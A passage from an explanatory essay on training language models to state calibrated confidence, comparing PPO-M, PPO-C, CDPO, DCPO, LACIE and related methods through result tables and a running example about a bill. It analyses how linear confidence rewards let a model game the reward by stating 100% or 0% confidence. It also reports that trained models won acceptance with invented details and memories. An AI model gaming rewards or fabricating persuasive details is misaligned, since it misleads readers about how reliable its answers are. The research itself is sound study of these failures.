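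PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes how the reward is computed. The developers remove the confidence statement, let the reward model score the bare answer, and compare that score, r, with a running average, r̄. At each step, the new running average is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the current batch's mean. The reward is

r + v(r − r̄)(q − 0.5),

where q is the stated confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and v is a scaling factor, set to 2 in the main experiments. (Leng and colleagues call it w, which here already stands for the correctness weight.) Suppose the running average is 1 and a page about the bill scores 1.5. It earns 2.0 with a stated confidence of 100%, 1.5 with 50% and 1.0 with 0%. A page that scores 0.5 earns 0 with 100% and 1.0 with 0%. Removing the statement would by itself bring k to zero. The extra term makes confidence matter again, but ties it to how well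 the answer scored.

CDPO applies PPO-M's idea to DPO. It adds the two comparisons between high and low confidence to the ordinary DPO loss, and it keeps that loss so that the model can still distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones.

The table shows results for Llama3-8B. The calibration figures come from CommonsenseQA with direct answers. MT-Bench (80 multi-turn questions) and Arena-Hard (500 technical requests) test general helpfulness.

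| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.173 | 0.582 | 76.4% | 8.00 | 14.6 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 0.222 | 0.511 | 77.5% | 7.81 | 13.4 |
| PPO-M | 0.121 | 0.557 | 77.1% | 8.05 | 14.1 |
| PPO-C | 0.046 | 0.584 | 77.0% | 7.87 | 13.7 |

Compared with ordinary PPO, PPO-C cut ECE by almost three quarters but was slightly less helpful. The loss may come from the confidence requests rather than the repair, because PPO with the same requests and no repair did slightly worse on both helpfulness tests. Leng and colleagues suspect that repeating the request makes the training prompts less varied. When they put the request in all single-turn prompts instead of a quarter of them, PPO-M's MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 7.74.

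Using PPO-M and PPO-C together gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.177, no better than ordinary PPO. This isn't too surprising, since PPO-C removes the confidence score before the retrained reward model can evaluate it.

For CDPO, the fairest comparison is with a model that received more ordinary DPO on the same data. These are the results for Mistral-7B:

| Training | ECE, CommonsenseQA, direct | AUROC | ECE, GSM8K, with reasoning | AUROC |
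|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.177 | 0.574 | 0.418 | 0.525 |
| More DPO on the same data | 0.116 | 0.549 | 0.346 | 0.595 |
| CDPO | 0.051 | 0.617 | 0.189 | 0.718 |

About half of the improvement on CommonsenseQA, and a third on GSM8K, came from the extra data alone. But on SciQ's science questions, answered directly, CDPO was less well calibrated than additional ordinary DPO training, with an ECE of 0.097 against 0.015.

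### Payments that are linear in confidence

PPO-C's reward changes with stated confidence at a rate of v(r − r̄), which doesn't depend on q. A model therefore gets the most reward by stating 100% confidence in any answer that scores above average, however slightly, and 0% in any answer that scores below it. Better information about the truth wouldn't fix this. If developers replaced r with the outcome a, and r̄ with the share of all claims that prove right, the rate would average v times the difference between p and that share. If half of all claims were right, a model would do best by stating 100% confidence in the claim about the bill, which has a 60% chance of being right.

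Setting v to 2 also puts PPO-C exactly at a limit like the one on λ. At a stated confidence of 0%, the reward is r − (v/2)(r − r̄), which equals r̄ for any answer when v = 2. A terrible page about the bill with a stated confidence of 0% would then get the same reward as an average one. With v = 4, the reward at 0% would be 2r̄ − r, so the worst pages would get the highest reward.

A penalty on the absolute gap |q − a| has the same fault, since it favors certainty whenever p is above 50%. Tan and colleagues raise this objection to DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), a method from Ma and colleagues that uses an absolute gap. The objection is only partly right, because the effect depends on what the model's stated confidence is compared with. Ma and colleagues compare it both with the answer's own outcome and with the accuracy of a group of answers to the same question. If each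 of eight sampled answers has a 60% chance of being right, the median group accuracy is 62.5%, and stating that number minimizes the average absolute gap to the group's accuracy. An absolute-gap penalty can therefore favor a nearly honest confidence when the target is already an average.

This works for math problems, where some sampled answers are right and others wrong, but it fails for the bill. If all eight samples predict that the bill will pass, the group's accuracy is either 100% or 0%, so the penalty again favors certainty. Sampling more answers averages out the variation in what the model writes but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about what Congress will do.

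PPO-M and PPO-C also have the problem of treating the reward model's score as a measure of correctness. Leng and colleagues designed them to work without known answers, so a well-written page with a wrong forecast counts as a good answer that deserves high confidence. Changing the reward formula wouldn't help. Suppose developers penalized the squared gap between q and an indicator that is 1 if the page scores above average. Training would then push q toward the probability that the page scores above average, which could be 90% for a bill with a 60% chance of passing.

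Developers who have resolved claims can avoid both faults by keeping only PPO-C's first step, which scores the page without its final number, and adding a Brier reward for that number. k would then be zero for that number, so λ could stay at or below the correctness weight w without leaving the number overstated.

### Why measured calibration improved anyway

The improvement seems to come mostly from lower overall confidence. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC was 0.582 after ordinary PPO and 0.584 after PPO-C, so the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Adding ECE and accuracy, as before, gives an average confidence of about 94% after ordinary PPO and 82% after PPO-C. Accuracy was 77%, so the lower confidence happened to be closer to it. At that accuracy, a model that stated 80% confidence for every answer would have had an ECE of 0.03, better than PPO-C's 0.046.

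On other questions, stated confidence matched accuracy poorly. When Llama3-8B answered GSM8K problems directly after PPO-C, it was right 10% of the time, but its average confidence was about 91%, higher than on CommonsenseQA. PPO-M showed the same pattern. On TruthfulQA, Leng and colleagues found that the most common confidence score moved from 10 to 9. After PPO-M, Mistral-7B had an accuracy of 88.8% on SciQ, an ECE of 0.011 and an AUROC of 0.509. A model with the same accuracy that always gave a confidence score of 9 would have had an ECE of 0.012 and an AUROC of 0.5.

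The linear reward for confidence didn't drive every confidence score to 0 or 10, probably because the running average kept pace with the answers' rewards. As long as the model can't tell which of its answers will score above average, the pushes toward higher and lower confidence roughly cancel. Leng and colleagues also tried PPO-C with the average fixed at its starting value. Average confidence was then 100% on GSM8K and about 99.7% on CommonsenseQA. A linear reward would have this effect if most answers came to score above the fixed average as training improved them.

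Cancellation doesn't explain why confidence fell below the roughly 93% the model stated before PPO. Answers to prompts that asked for a confidence level may have scored slightly below the running average, which would favor lower stated confidence. Raising v from 0.5 to 2 lowered the estimated average confidence from 92% to 82%, while the MT-Bench score fell from 8.03 to 7.87. These results suggest that v mainly controls the general level of confidence, and a developer would have to retune it for questions of a different difficulty.

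The evidence that CDPO improved calibration is stronger. Its AUROC of 0.718 on GSM8K shows that its scores did help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

### A confidence field that raters never see

A developer can have the model write its answer first and then its confidence in a separate field. Software removes that field before raters or the reward model see the answer. DCPO, a method from Ma and colleagues, also separates the training updates. The reward for a correct answer changes only the probabilities of the reasoning tokens, and the calibration reward changes only those of the confidence tokens.

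The DCPO paper argues that accuracy and calibration interfere with each other when a single reward combines them. If an overconfident model tends to be more confident when it is right, an update that raises accuracy also tends to raise confidence, which makes calibration worse. On five sets of math problems, DCPO lowered Qwen3-8B's average ECE from 0.435 to 0.128. It matched the accuracy of GRPO trained on correctness alone and exceeded that of RLCR, the equal-weight Brier method of Damani and colleagues, by 4.3%.

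Separate updates would also relax the upper limit on λ. A combined reward reinforces a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence because the calibration reward applies to the whole text, including the answer. If the calibration reward applied only to the confidence tokens, it wouldn't directly reinforce the wrong answer. The same network produces both parts, though, so an update aimed at one can still affect the other.

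There is some reason to expect little interference. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training a model with the equal-weight Brier reward. Before training, the model was confident in most of its wrong answers, and afterwards it was usually uncertain when wrong. Measurements of its internal states suggested that it already held information about its uncertainty before training, and that training mostly changed how the last layers turned this information into a stated number.

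Ma and colleagues used no human ratings, so nobody has shown that a hidden field still works after preference training. Separate updates wouldn't be enough if the reward model still received the number as input. A page that leads the model to state 90% would then score higher than one that leads it to state 60%, and training would reinforce the more one-sided page even though no preference reward applied to the number directly. Developers would also have to hide the number from the reward model and be careful with public ratings. If users see the field before clicking thumbs-up, their preference for confidence will still affect the data.

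### Judging confidence by its effect on a listener

Hiding the confidence number doesn't change the tone of the text. Another approach rewards the model based on what a reader comes to believe, whatever mix of numbers, hedges and tone led to that belief.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained a "speaker" model with the help of a simulated listener. The speaker wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. The listener, another language model, gave the probability that it would accept each answer. It was supposed to judge only how confident the answer sounded, but it had trouble ignoring what it knew, so the researchers replaced the answer itself with "[ANSWER REMOVED]". They counted an answer as accepted if the probability was above 0.66, the median, and ranked the four possible results:

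right and accepted = wrong and rejected > right and rejected > wrong and accepted

They then trained the speaker on these preferences with DPO. For Mistral-7B, the AUROC of the listener's probabilities rose from 0.54 to 0.74, compared with 0.58 after training on correctness alone. The speaker also declined to answer 25% of the test questions, up from 1%, although the training data contained no refusals.

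The effect also appeared with human judges. Five annotators judged answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. They accepted 32 wrong answers out of 79 from the original model and 17 out of 78 from the trained one, while the number of right answers they accepted barely changed (31 and 30). The test was small, but the drop in accepted wrong answers was statistically significant.

The single threshold limits what the speaker can learn. If each step in the ranking were worth the same amount, a speaker would do best by sounding acceptable whenever its chance of being right was above two thirds, and it would gain nothing by distinguishing a 70% claim from a 99% one. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* fixes this by averaging over many thresholds, which turns the reward into a proper scoring rule.

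Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, apply a proper rule to the reader directly. They call a model calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. Their training has two stages:

1. The model writes many paragraphs on a topic, and a stronger model merges them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs name the same band, the summary gives that answer about 90% confidence. The researchers fine-tune the model on these summaries.
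2. The model writes new paragraphs, and a simulated reader uses each one to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a question. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer.

With human readers, Band and colleagues' model had an ECE of 0.116, compared with 0.404 for a model trained only to be factual, and accuracy was about 60% for both. The first stage alone reached an ECE of 0.163. The model used a wide range of confidence levels that matched its accuracy fairly well, whereas PPO-M came close to always stating its average accuracy on SciQ. On biographies, a task Band and colleagues' model hadn't trained on, its ECE was 0.266 against 0.601.

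This reward covers tone in principle. Suppose the page about the bill ends with an honest 60%, but its assertive prose leads the reader to forecast 75%. The logarithmic reward computed from the reader's forecast would fall by 0.054 on average, while a Brier reward computed from the stated number wouldn't change. But if developers add a preference reward that favors assertive prose, the earlier formulas still apply, with the reader's forecast in place of q. Scoring the reader's forecast makes the calibration reward cover more of the text, but it doesn't lower k.

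It also matters whether the simulated reader reacts to tone as people do. Band and colleagues point out that when a text lists answers with percentages, the reader only has to extract them, and that many of their model's confidence statements take this form. A simulated reader that learned to copy the percentages would ignore the surrounding prose, so the model could make that prose as assertive as raters liked.

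### Confidence carried by the wording of an argument

PPO-C can remove a line such as "Confidence: 9" without changing the answer, but a page of argument expresses most of its confidence through the wording of its claims. "The committee will clear the bill in May" makes a claim and expresses certainty about it, and changing "will" to "may" changes both. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could hide a short trivia answer and leave the tone intact. If a page argues that the bill will pass, hiding the words "will pass" would conceal very little of the answer, because every paragraph points to that conclusion.

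Besides hedges and emphasis, an answer's details and tone can also convey confidence. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that models made answers convincing with extra details and invented memories, such as having seen a film "on the big screen". Their trained model added more details and sometimes took a superior tone, giving "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its reason for a correct answer. A filter that looks for phrases like "I'm certain" would miss most of this.

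Readers also can't infer much about accuracy from the wording of some current reasoning models. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had a judge model rate how decisive each step of a model's written reasoning sounded, from 0 to 1. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 0.67 on legal questions, where it was right 76% of the time, and 0.68 on a very hard expert exam, where it was right 6% of the time. Three ways of measuring the model's internal confidence often gave different results for the same text, so it isn't clear what developers should train the wording to match. Prompts that had helped ordinary models match their wording to their confidence mostly failed on reasoning models.

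Developers can correct the wording after preference training. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, estimate how confident a text sounds to a range of readers, adjust the average to match past accuracy, and look up hedges that readers interpret at about the adjusted level. A language model then rewrites the text with those hedges. If answers that sound 80% certain are right 60% of the time, the rewritten versions should sound about 60% certain. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% on the kind of questions used to fit the adjustment. But if preference training has made every claim sound equally certain, the adjustment lowers them all by the same amount, unless developers supply another signal of which claims are more likely to be right, such as agreement among repeated answers. Yeh and colleagues also used language models as the readers, so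 whether people would interpret the hedges the same way needs a separate test.

Another option is to break the argument into claims. *LoVeC* (2025) describes a model that gives each statement in a long text a confidence score from 0 to 10, with a logarithmic reward for matching the score to the statement's factual accuracy. Software can remove these scores before raters see the page. The claims about committee votes can also be checked long before the bill's outcome is known. But the sentences stay as assertive as before, so the scores don't protect a reader who ignores them.

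Developers could at least measure how much confidence the wording conveys. They could remove the final number from the page, ask readers for their own forecasts, and compare these with the outcomes of many bills. If the hidden field gives a well-calibrated 60% and readers of the page say 75%, the page is making them 15 percentage points too confident.

The choice of evidence would be the hardest part to correct, because a page could mislead readers even if every sentence on it were true and properly hedged. For example, readers might forecast an 80% chance that a bill will pass because the page leaves out a senator's promise to block it. A reward based on readers' forecasts would eventually penalize the omission, but only if the omission misleads the simulated reader in the same way it misleads people.
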